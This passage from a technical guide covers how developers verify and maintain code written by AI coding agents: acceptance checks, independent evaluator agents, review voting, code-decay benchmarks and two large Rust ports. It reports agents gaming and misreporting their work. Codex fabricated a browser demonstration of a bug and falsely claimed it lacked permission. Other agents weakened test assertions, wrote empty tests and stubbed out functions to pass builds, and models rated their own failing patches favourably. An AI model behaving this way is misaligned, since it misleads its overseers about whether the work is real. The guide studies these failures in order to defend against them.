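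To catch early claims of completion, you can search the conversation for the point where the agent said a feature was finished. Just before that, there should be a result from the relevant check, produced after the last edit. If there is only a successful build followed by "the legend should now display correctly", the agent never looked at the output. With a feature list, `git log -p feature_list.json` shows when each `passes` field changed, and a commit that changes thirty of them at once is suspicious.

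When one of these signs appears, the useful part of the log is its first occurrence, because later sessions may only be reacting to that mistake. Huntley does this routinely, and in *everything is a ralph loop* he advises watching the loop, finding the cause of each kind of failure and changing the set-up so that it can't happen again. He also suggests that beginners have the loop pause after each task until a person tells it to continue.

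## Judging finished work independently of the agent that did it

A log can also contain evidence that looks good but is worthless. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex, around mid-2025, to find the commit that had introduced a bug in a program's interface. He gave it a range of dates to search. Codex first named a commit outside that range, then one or two that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory, Codex reported that it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

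Luu then asked for a video recorded in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video made with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser from a script. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu was suspicious, so he tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had fabricated the demonstration by building an artificial browser environment designed to show the bug.

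This was an older model, but Luu's experience isn't unique. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a collection of incidents from GitHub that lists fabricated success reports among the failures of coding agents. Luu had asked for sensible evidence, a test and a video, but the agent whose answer he doubted had produced both.

### Why a passing check may prove little

How much a pass should reassure you depends on how often faulty work would pass too. Suppose a share g of an agent's finished jobs is sound. A check passes all of those, but it also passes a share m of the faulty jobs. The chance that a job is sound, given that it passed, is

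P = g / (g + (1 − g)m)

If half the jobs are sound and the check misses one faulty job in ten, a pass raises the chance that a job is sound from 50% to 91%. If the check misses eight in ten, a pass raises that chance only to 56%.

Tests written by agents can miss many bugs. For *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. They then planted up to 120 small bugs in each project, such as a plus swapped for a minus, and counted how many the tests caught. On average, the agents' tests caught more than the human ones, but the lead shrank as projects grew, and Codex's tests roughly matched the human ones on projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines. Much of the lead also came from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times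 as many tests as people had, and each covered 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for a Codex test.

Pasternak and colleagues also replaced every function with a stub that does nothing useful. A test that still passes after this isn't testing what the function does. One example would be a test that calls placeBox and only confirms that the call ends without an error. These empty tests were most common in Rust projects and, among the three agents, in Claude Code's work.

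In 75 of 675 logged Codex runs (11.1%), the agent kept a test with a faulty criterion for correct behaviour. Sometimes it had recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that required it. Sometimes it weakened an assertion until it no longer tested the intended property. In more than half the runs, the agent never measured which parts of the code the tests reached.

A log full of test runs is no better as evidence. Chen and Peng found that agents ran their own new test files an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed over 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, which let a test run without the real browser or database. A test with a mocked browser would not show where the legend ends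 up.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can show that a change passes, but not that the agent reached it legitimately. The agent may have edited even a good test, or copied the original fix from the project's history.

An agent can pass every test without altering any of them and still not build what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this with 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points each time the code doubles.

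*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a sign that agents were gaming the tests. That seems too harsh, because combinations of features are harder to get right and an honest agent would fail some too. Either way, passing the visible tests doesn't show that the features work together. For the chart, the visible tests might check that the legend fits and that tapping a line opens its label. A hidden test could tap the line nearest the legend on a narrow phone and check that the label doesn't cover the legend.

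### Agents judging their own work

If the checks are weak, an obvious next step is to ask the agent whether its work is correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable the answer is. They had models write patches for real software issues and rate the patches' correctness from 0 to 10. Sometimes the model rated a patch in the conversation where it had written it, and sometimes a user presented the same patch in a new conversation. The projects' tests showed which patches worked.

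Models rated their patches more favourably in the conversation where they wrote them than in a new one, particularly when the patches didn't work. For a randomly chosen pair of one working and one failing patch, the working one got the higher rating 99% of the time in a new conversation (counting a tie as half). This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

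The effect was worse for security. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code to lead the model to write something unsafe. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it reviewed the patch as its own earlier work. Letting models reason more didn't reliably help.

The experiment tested ten models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the size of the effect may have changed since. The cause is unclear. Telling a model that it had written the code produced little bias, and the effect was much weaker when the experimenters put another model's code in the same place in the conversation. This suggests that models somehow recognise their own answers. But in *Style, Not Self* (2026), five models, including GPT-5, wrote solutions to three sets of Python problems, and models mostly couldn't pick out their own code when asked to.

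Claude Haiku's preference for its own solutions, the only clear one in *Style, Not Self*, also disappeared. Whatever the cause, the easy remedy is to open a new conversation and present the code there for review.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic published a harness built around a separate judge. Agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no test for whether a layout is good.

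The engineer started with web pages. One agent, the generator, built a page, and another, the evaluator, scored it on four criteria that both had in their prompts:

| Criterion | What the evaluator asks | What counts against the page |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Do the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole? | A collection of unrelated parts |
| Originality | Are there signs of deliberate creative choices? | Stock components, or purple gradients over white cards |
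| Craft | Are the spacing, contrast and type sizes sound? | Broken fundamentals |
| Functionality | Can users find the main actions and finish their tasks? | Users having to guess |

Design quality and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The engineer also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its judgments would match the engineer's taste.

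The evaluator used Playwright to navigate the live page and take screenshots before writing its critique. The generator then either refined the design or started a different one. Runs lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. For a fictional Dutch art museum, the ninth round produced a polished dark page. In the tenth, the generator replaced it with a 3D room that had paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

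Scores generally rose before levelling off, but the engineer often preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, so saving every round is worthwhile. The criteria also influenced the generator directly. Even the first pages, made before any critique, were better than pages made without the criteria, and the phrase "museum quality" pushed designs towards a similar look.

For whole applications, the engineer added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would spread into everything built on it. The generator then worked in sprints, one feature at a time.

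Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The contract for a game maker's level editor had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running program, tested its server and database, and graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

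*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* gives two of these findings. A rectangle fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag because nothing called the function that fills the area. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server treated the word "reorder" in the URL as a frame number. The generator could act on either finding without investigating further.

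### The game maker with and without the harness

The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The times and costs are from *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*:

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Layout | Panels left most of the window empty | The editor used the whole window |
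| Playing a game | Characters appeared but didn't respond to input | The character moved, but overlapped a platform and met a wall too high to jump |

The single agent's program looked roughly right until the engineer tried to play the game. The connection between the characters and the code that runs the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

The harness clearly produced the better program, but the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the two runs were building different things. The harness also cost 22 times as much, and nobody tried spending $200 on repeated attempts by one agent. With a person available, it would have been cheaper to play the $9 version for a minute and report that the controls didn't work.

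In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the sprint. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that a person would have made differently and rewrote its prompt to address them. After several rounds, the final version still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

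Once Opus 4.6 had made the sprints unnecessary, the engineer ran the evaluator only after the build. The generator could now do some tasks alone that had previously needed an evaluator, and for those the evaluator was unnecessary overhead. It still helped with harder parts. In a music program that took about four hours and cost $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture any sound. It was less useful for judging musical taste, since Claude can't hear.

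Osmani reports a similar pattern from Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files. A separate evaluator with a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring the work, raised success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Ten points was the best case, and files are easier to grade than screens. To decide whether an evaluator is worth paying for, a developer can count the real faults it finds that the ordinary checks missed, and remove it if it finds none over several runs.

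### Reviewers that always find something

A strict evaluator can also report faults that don't matter. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. An agent that acts on all of them adds unnecessary layers of code and writes tests for cases that can't happen. The guide suggests limiting findings to faults that affect correctness or the stated requirements. PhotoStructure's *Most AI code reviews are noise. Here's how to fix that* (2026) goes further and requires a real failing scenario for each issue. For the chart, a reviewer would have to report something like "at 344 pixels the legend covers the last data point" rather than "the positioning may be fragile".

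Two agents can also get stuck passing a change back and forth. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the Claude Code team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. People see only the findings that survive the vote, in order of severity. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly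 40%, the team would have undone about 20% more changes in total. The models probably improved over those months too, so the review process may not explain all of the improvement.

Luu has tried several ways of rejecting false bug reports:

- Independent agents repeatedly try to reproduce the bug.
- Agents with different personas review it, including contrarians.
- The agent has to produce something a person can inspect, such as a video.
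- One agent reviews the video while another reviews the code that made it.

He says that all of the methods helped, and that using different personas was better value for money than reviewing the video and its code separately, but he publishes no figures. Separate reviews might have exposed the fabricated video, because the code would have shown the artificial browser environment.

Luu thinks this filtering matters at least as much as the model. His acquaintance Dennis Snell spent a day sorting through security reports that Anthropic had generated with its Mythos model, and found real vulnerabilities mixed with a lot of junk. Luu, using a model he believes was somewhat weaker, had no known false reports.

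Votes from copies of one model are less independent than they look. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of faults will both miss 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they have the same blind spots. paddo therefore has a model from another company review changes after Claude has reviewed them. In 45 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. In one case, the program counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

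These figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. paddo also didn't compare these results with a second review by Claude, which would have found some of the bugs too. But another model is easy to try, provided that something verifies its findings before an agent acts on them.

A reviewer must also have read the work. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Reviews That Read Nothing*, found that for a third of the software images in one set of systems, the next AI reviewer would have had nothing to read. Two precautions are to make the reviewer list the commit and files it examined, and to occasionally plant an obvious fault and check whether the reviewer reports it.

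### Keeping the measure out of the agent's reach

To stop an agent from making its own test easier, Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, divides a project's files by how much power they have over the result. The examples for the chart are illustrative:

| Files | What the agent may do | For the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Change them | The code that draws the chart and legend |
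| Propose | Suggest a change, with evidence, for a person to decide | The rule that each entry has its line's colour |
| Frozen | Nothing | The legend check, its test data and the approved screenshots |

The agent may add a check for a failure it has observed, but it must not weaken an existing check or lower a threshold. It also must not change a feature and the measure of that feature in the same round. File permissions or a hook must enforce these limits. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* points out that a rules file is only prose, which an agent may or may not read and act on.

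Kenny also keeps the agent that writes the code separate from whatever tests it. A driver sends a request that a person wrote or approved, through the same screen or interface a user would use. It then records any lasting effects, because a screen can look complete even when nothing was stored. If the product contains its own agent, that agent starts with a fresh conversation. Otherwise, it might succeed by using information that no user would give it.

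Before each round, a short test checks that the data, services and running code match the recorded version. If they don't, the harness records no score. Without this test, the browser might still be showing an old version of the page, and an agent might try to repair a legend that was already correct.

Kenny is similarly cautious about a model that judges pictures, and doesn't let it decide anything until its rankings agree with repeated human rankings. The post gives no results from these methods, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning. But they address the failures in this section fairly directly, and most take only some set-up time.

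### Accepting the work

1. **Look at the tests first.** List every test that changed since the run began. New tests are fine, but each edit to an old one needs a reason, and Anthropic's training material suggests rejecting any repair that touches a test. For a bug, have the agent write a test that reproduces it, confirm that the test fails for the expected reason and commit it before the repair starts.

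2. **Ask for original output.** "All tests pass" is a claim. The evidence is the command, its full output and exit code, the commit it ran on, and screenshots with their widths. For a video, ask for the script that recorded it too, and look for mocks, invented data or a special page.

3. **Rebuild the program yourself.** Use a clean copy, in an isolated environment, so that files left over from the run can't affect the result:

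```bash
start=$(cat ../logs/start-commit)          # saved before the run
git diff --stat "$start" HEAD -- tests     # which tests changed?
git worktree add --detach ../accept HEAD   # a clean copy
cd ../accept && npm ci && npm run build
../checks/all.sh                           # the protected checks
git rev-parse HEAD                         # the version under test
```

If the build writes the commit's identifier into the page, you can compare it with the last line to confirm that the browser is displaying this version. For a bug, you can also run the same steps on the old version in the normal environment, which is how Luu found the fabrication.

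4. **Break something on purpose.** Move the legend 50 pixels to the right, or replace the body of placeBox with a line that returns nothing. At least one check should fail. If they all pass, their earlier passes say nothing about the legend. Undo the change afterwards.

5. **Run a few checks the agent has never seen.** These should combine features, such as a long legend, a narrow phone and an open label.

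6. **Try the riskiest parts by hand.** Start with whatever no check covers and whatever would do the most damage. The Claude Code team always has a person approve changes to billing and automatic updates. Then try the places where parts meet, since the game maker's characters looked fine until someone pressed a key. For the chart, open the page on a real phone, tap several lines, turn the phone sideways and save the image for the newsletter. Where the program stores something, reload the page and see whether it is still there.

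Also reviewing a few features at random is worthwhile, but not enough to rely on. If 7 of the 71 features awaiting review after h0bb3's overnight run were broken, ten random picks would miss all seven about one time in three.

7. **Turn each missed fault into a check.** Run the new check on the faulty version, where it should fail, and only then have the agent make the repair. Keep it with the protected checks. Luu has a pipeline that does part of this from customers' support tickets. It drafts a repair for a person to review and tries to extend the tests so that they would find the bug again.

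Some faults take judgment to catch, such as a legend that is readable but ugly. Checks for them can go into the evaluator's criteria, or into what Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) calls a verification skill, a file of written steps for a check that a person keeps doing by hand. Hernandez (2026), in *Reviewer-gates*, adds a rule to a reviewing agent after each new kind of fault and doesn't let the coding agent finish until the reviewers pass its work. Hernandez has made more than 50 pull requests this way and is very satisfied with them, but the claim that a fault with a rule "never gets through again" is optimistic when the reviewer is a model.

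The faulty versions are therefore worth saving too. The Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model that doesn't raise the reviewer's score. A developer with ten saved faults can do the same in an evening. The test cases should include a few sound versions, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

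## What long runs leave behind in the code

A developer who accepts code that an agent wrote overnight knows that it draws the current chart correctly. How easily an agent can later add a second kind of chart or a version for printing depends on how the first run organised the code, which acceptance tests barely measure.

Even after a single change, an agent's code can work and still be poorly designed. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, gives agents a basic score for solutions that work and a "tasteful" score for those that also satisfy a judge of code quality and some design preferences. In July, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported basic and tasteful scores of 56.8% and 15.9% for GPT-5.5, and 46.5% and 29.1% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 solved more tasks, but only about a quarter of its working solutions were tasteful,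 compared with nearly two thirds of Fable 5's. Later that month, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each produced 33 tasteful solutions. All three did so on only 13 of the same tasks, so a good score doesn't guarantee good design on a particular job.

A judge's taste is fairly soft evidence, though. It matters more whether the next change becomes harder to make.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

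Most coding benchmarks can't test this because each task starts from code that people wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents extend their own code repeatedly. The March version had 20 problems divided into 93 checkpoints, and the revised version (2026) has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints.

Each checkpoint adds requirements that the agent hasn't seen. One problem starts with a program that makes scheduled backups, and later checkpoints add compressed archives, verification and backups that skip unchanged files. The agent receives a description of the program's commands and outputs with some examples, but no tests and no advice on how to organise the code. Hidden tests then check the output.

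The benchmark also measures the code itself in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of branches in a function, such as "if" statements and loops. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

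Suppose the chart program has a 100-line drawing function with a CC of 20, and two helpers, each with 25 lines and a CC of 4. Their masses are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200/240, or 0.83. Splitting the drawing function into five functions with a CC of 5 each would reduce erosion to zero. The cut-off is crude, since a function with a CC of 11 counts fully towards erosion and one with a CC of 10 doesn't.

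Verbosity is the share of lines that match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other lines. One wasteful pattern is converting data to text and back just to copy it. If 60 of 400 lines match a pattern and 80 are duplicates, with 20 lines in both groups, verbosity is 120/400, or 0.30.

### What the scores show

None of the 15 agents in the revised paper solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict rule, which also requires the agent to have solved every earlier checkpoint. That rule makes agents appear to get worse at later checkpoints even if they don't. An agent with a constant 42% chance of solving each of five checkpoints would score about 14%. When only the tests for the current checkpoint counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

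Measurements of the code are better evidence of decay. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem with eight checkpoints, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The function handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, without a helper. Across all runs, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. The agents mostly made the code worse by copying it, which a good primitive prevents.

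*SlopCodeBench* also compares the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the open-source code averaged 0.34 and 0.19. It reports that erosion grows five times as fast in the agents' code, and verbosity seven times as fast. These rates overstate the difference because they compare a checkpoint, which adds whole features, with a commit, which may change one line.

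A prompt listing bad habits to avoid improved code quality but did not help with decay. It cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but strict passes fell from 29 checkpoints to 18. Of the three models tested with the prompt, only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with. Telling the agent to plan first had similar effects.

Newer models appear on a leaderboard from late 2026, in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*:

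| Model and effort setting | Strict passes | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

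The best strict score has risen by just three checkpoints, from 29 to 32 out of 196, but the code itself has improved more. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the average for the open-source projects, although its erosion is still well above theirs. More effort improved both measures for Opus 5.5 and Astra, but it cost three to four times as much.

The verbosity figures are safer for comparing the models with each other than with human projects, because they conflict with another column on the leaderboard. Snorkel AI's definition of verbosity includes every line that matches a wasteful pattern, but the other column puts that share alone at 82.6% for Astra, and both figures can't be right. The leaderboard's averages also don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

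### Do 75% of agents break earlier tests?

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the source of the claim that over 75% of coding agents break previously passing tests more and more often, but its result is about tasks, not agents.

They took 100 tasks from the histories of 68 Python projects. Each task starts with an old version of a project and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent, the architect, looks at which of the newer version's tests fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, implements them. The two repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The score depends on how much of the gap each round has closed:

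EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

where aᵢ is the share of the gap closed after round i (negative if the agents have made things worse than at the start) and γ sets how much extra weight later rounds get.

Most of the 20 models got through fewer than 25% of tasks without a regression, meaning a test that used to pass and then failed. Only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. These rates are low partly because each task has many rounds in which something can go wrong. If the risk of a regression were 6.7% per round, only a quarter of 20-round tasks would avoid one (0.933^20).

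The evidence that regressions became more frequent in later rounds is weak. They did for 12 of the 20 models, but 20 coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. For 11 models, each regression also affected a smaller part of the test suite as the rounds went on.

Regressions are still a serious problem. *TDAD* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents in which they were among the most common reasons for rejection. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), published in November, agents worked through a chain of requests on the same project. Depending on the model, regressions made up 37% to 55% of first failures. Among the 1,251 regressions that broke an existing test, 89% broke something the agent had built itself for an earlier request. It no longer had that conversation and had never seen the tests. One agent decided there was "no earlier decorator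 contract to preserve" and redesigned code that it had written a few requests before. (A third of all the failures may have been the benchmark's fault, for example because a test was stricter than the specification.)

It is less clear that untidy code causes these failures. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), at most 24% of the agents' attempts passed all their tests through three successive changes. But where the earlier tests still passed, the agents' code was as good a starting point for the next change as the developers' own. The paper therefore recommends prioritizing earlier tests over reviews of style or structure. However, bad structure might take many more than three changes to do harm.

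### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

The best-known argument that agents harm codebases over time comes from Dex Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, whose experiments with Ralph loops are described earlier. He was more hopeful in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025), where he argued that models could already get "really far" in complex codebases. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (10 September 2026), he said that agents do excellent work on well-defined tasks but still ruin a codebase over a long series of changes. He explained that agents imitate the code they find, so one bad decision leads to others like it.

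For three or four months, HumanLayer ran a lightly supervised "software factory" and left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. They didn't. The program grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four processes that communicated in several ways, and the company eventually archived all of it.

HumanLayer originally sold a way for agents to ask people for approval through Slack or email. It now sells a code editor and a shared online workspace for using agents on large codebases while engineers keep control of the architecture. Horthy therefore has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of leaving agents unattended. The experiment also had no comparison, such as a second factory that stopped every week to restructure. It is decent evidence that agents won't fix a messy project unless asked, but it doesn't show that they are unable to.

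In August, Horthy also ran newer models on part of SlopCodeBench, a test summarised in Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026). Each set-up made one attempt at six problems, with 30 checkpoints in total. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 10 checkpoints under the strict rule, and Kimi K3 passed eight with one provider and seven with another. The two leaders' 33% pass rate is much higher than the scores on the full benchmark, but SlopCodeBench classes four of the six problems as easy, compared with a third of the full set. Horthy calls the results directional and thinks the rules for wasteful code may be too strict.

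### Two large rewrites

While those programs were decaying, other developers used agents to port much larger ones to new languages, apparently with great success:

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust | TypeScript to over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Approach | Everything at once | Piece by piece, while releases continued |
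| Checks | The existing tests, with over a million assertions, and at least two reviewing agents per change | Automated tests |
| Supervision | One engineer, watching closely | Human review (headlines credited one engineer) |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the first in detail. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new program. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, tried the process on three files and then started on all 1,448. At peak, 64 agents worked at once. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong.

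Sumner monitored the run for most of its 11 days and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions rather than the code. For instance, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Before merging the port on 14 May, he also checked that the tests were really running.

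By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or about one per 41,000 lines of Rust. All have since been fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one such case, which the million assertions missed, a debugging check contained code that the program needed. Rust removes such checks from the released version, so that code no longer ran there. The assertions also missed a temporary value of 64 that an agent had left where the original used 2,048, and large projects ran into the lower limit.

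The port also fixed 128 old bugs. The new code still has about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, a keyword that switches off some of Rust's protection against memory errors, and the team plans to reduce that number gradually. Willison found signs of the unreleased Rust version inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code was already using it. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of Fable 5, so he isn't a neutral source.

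GitHub's port took almost the opposite approach. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work was merged in 128 pull requests, with a bridge that let the old JavaScript and the new Rust call each other. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents.

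Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. They left out the human reviews and the automated tests. The reviewers probably didn't check the code line by line, because 800,000 lines over 128 pull requests is more than 6,000 lines each on average.

### Why the rewrites went better

The obvious explanation is that a rewrite starts with a definition of correct behaviour. The new code can be checked against the old program and its tests, just as the C compiler project used GCC as its reference, whereas the developers of a new product are still deciding what it should do.

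The studies of regressions fit this quite well. In BOBA, agents mostly broke behaviour covered by tests they couldn't run. Sumner's agents also broke things during the Bun port, and tests kept switching between passing and failing for days. Chen and colleagues count a regression even if the next round repairs it, so the port would have failed by their standard. It succeeded because the tests exposed the breakages before anyone merged the code.

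The old program also determined the new one's structure. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, so people had already decided where each function belonged and the agents had little chance to design anything badly. This seems at least as important as the tests. It also means we can learn little from either port about whether agents design maintainable software.

Newer models are a weaker explanation for the difference between the Bun port and SlopCodeBench. Fable 5 wrote much of the Bun port but passed only 10 of Horthy's 30 checkpoints, so most of the difference has to come from the work and how people set it up. Better models do help, since Chen and colleagues found that each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones.

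Expert supervision is much harder to rule out. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself and spent most of those 11 days reading the agents' output, whereas HumanLayer deliberately supervised its factory lightly. OpenAI has described a useful comparison, a new product built under close supervision. Three engineers directed Codex for five months, starting without any human-written code, and produced about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests. This suggests a new product doesn't have to collapse at HumanLayer's 40,000 lines. But lines and pull requests only measure output, and HumanLayer's factory also produced plenty of it.

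Published accounts also favour success, because a company that abandons a port has little reason to write about it at length. Sumner warned of a "very high chance" that he would throw away the Bun port on 9 May, when it already passed 99.8% of its tests and was five days from being merged, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. Nobody knows how many ports fail for each one that succeeds, but the known failures include the attempts to convert curl, which missed some 200 bug fixes.

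Speed probably also helped. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how a rewrite planned for nine months used to take more than two years, because the old program kept gaining features that the new one then needed. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for such changes. GitHub's port took longer but went into the live product piece by piece, which avoids the same problem. Jaloza (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, describes another port to Rust, from Python, on a product that stayed live.

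The old program doesn't always provide such a strict standard. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a model translate Codex's command-line program from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks to guide improvements. Benchmarks can show that the new agent completes their tasks, but not that it handles every command as the old one did.

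On balance, the explanation is right but incomplete. Runnable tests for old behaviour clearly matter, and very likely so does having a structure that somebody has already worked out. It is unknown how much the supervising expert contributes. Running SlopCodeBench with the earlier checkpoints' tests visible to the agent, once with an engineer supervising and once without, could show this.

For a chart, somebody has to create both the tests and the structure. The tests can come from the last version a person approved, including its screenshots, and the structure can come from primitives such as placeBox.

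### Measuring decay during a run

A developer can measure most of this with ordinary tools. For a JavaScript project like the chart, two commands cover the code itself:

```bash
npx jscpd src                                    # duplicated lines
npx eslint src --rule 'complexity: [warn, 10]'   # functions with a CC above 10
```

It is best to run them before the agent starts and again after every few tasks, and save the results outside the agent's workspace. The trend matters more than the level, because an old project may start with a lot of duplication and still be pleasant to work on.

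| Sign | What to record | When to look into it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | The share of duplicated lines | It rises three times in a row |
| Function size | The number of functions with a CC above 10, and the length of the longest | The same function grows in three successive tasks |
| Regressions | Old tests that fail when the agent says it has finished | More than one task in ten breaks something |
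| Time per change | Minutes and tokens for a standard small change | It costs half as much again as at the start |

These limits are rules of thumb. Even if the measurements were pure noise, four in a row would be in rising order one time in 24, so a single warning justifies looking at the code but not stopping the run.

Time per change can be misleading, because later tasks are often harder. A fairer method is to repeat the same small job, such as adding a dashed line style to the chart, in a throwaway copy of the project every ten tasks or so. Each attempt needs a fresh session with the same model and settings. Agents vary a lot between attempts, so it is better to take the median of three. If the job used 60,000 tokens on Monday and 100,000 on Thursday, and the agent had to edit five files instead of two, the code has become harder to change, whatever its erosion score is.

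This is also the most trustworthy of the four signs because it directly measures what matters. Duplication and function size are proxies, and an agent could improve both by splitting one long function into ten pieces that nobody can understand separately.

### When to stop and restructure

The most urgent reason for an agent to stop is that it has broken something that used to work. It should repair the regression before it starts anything new, while the fault is still in the latest change.

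For the slower kinds of decay, restructuring is worthwhile if the work still to come will repay it. If restructuring costs R hours and then saves s hours on each of the n changes that remain, it pays when

n × s > R

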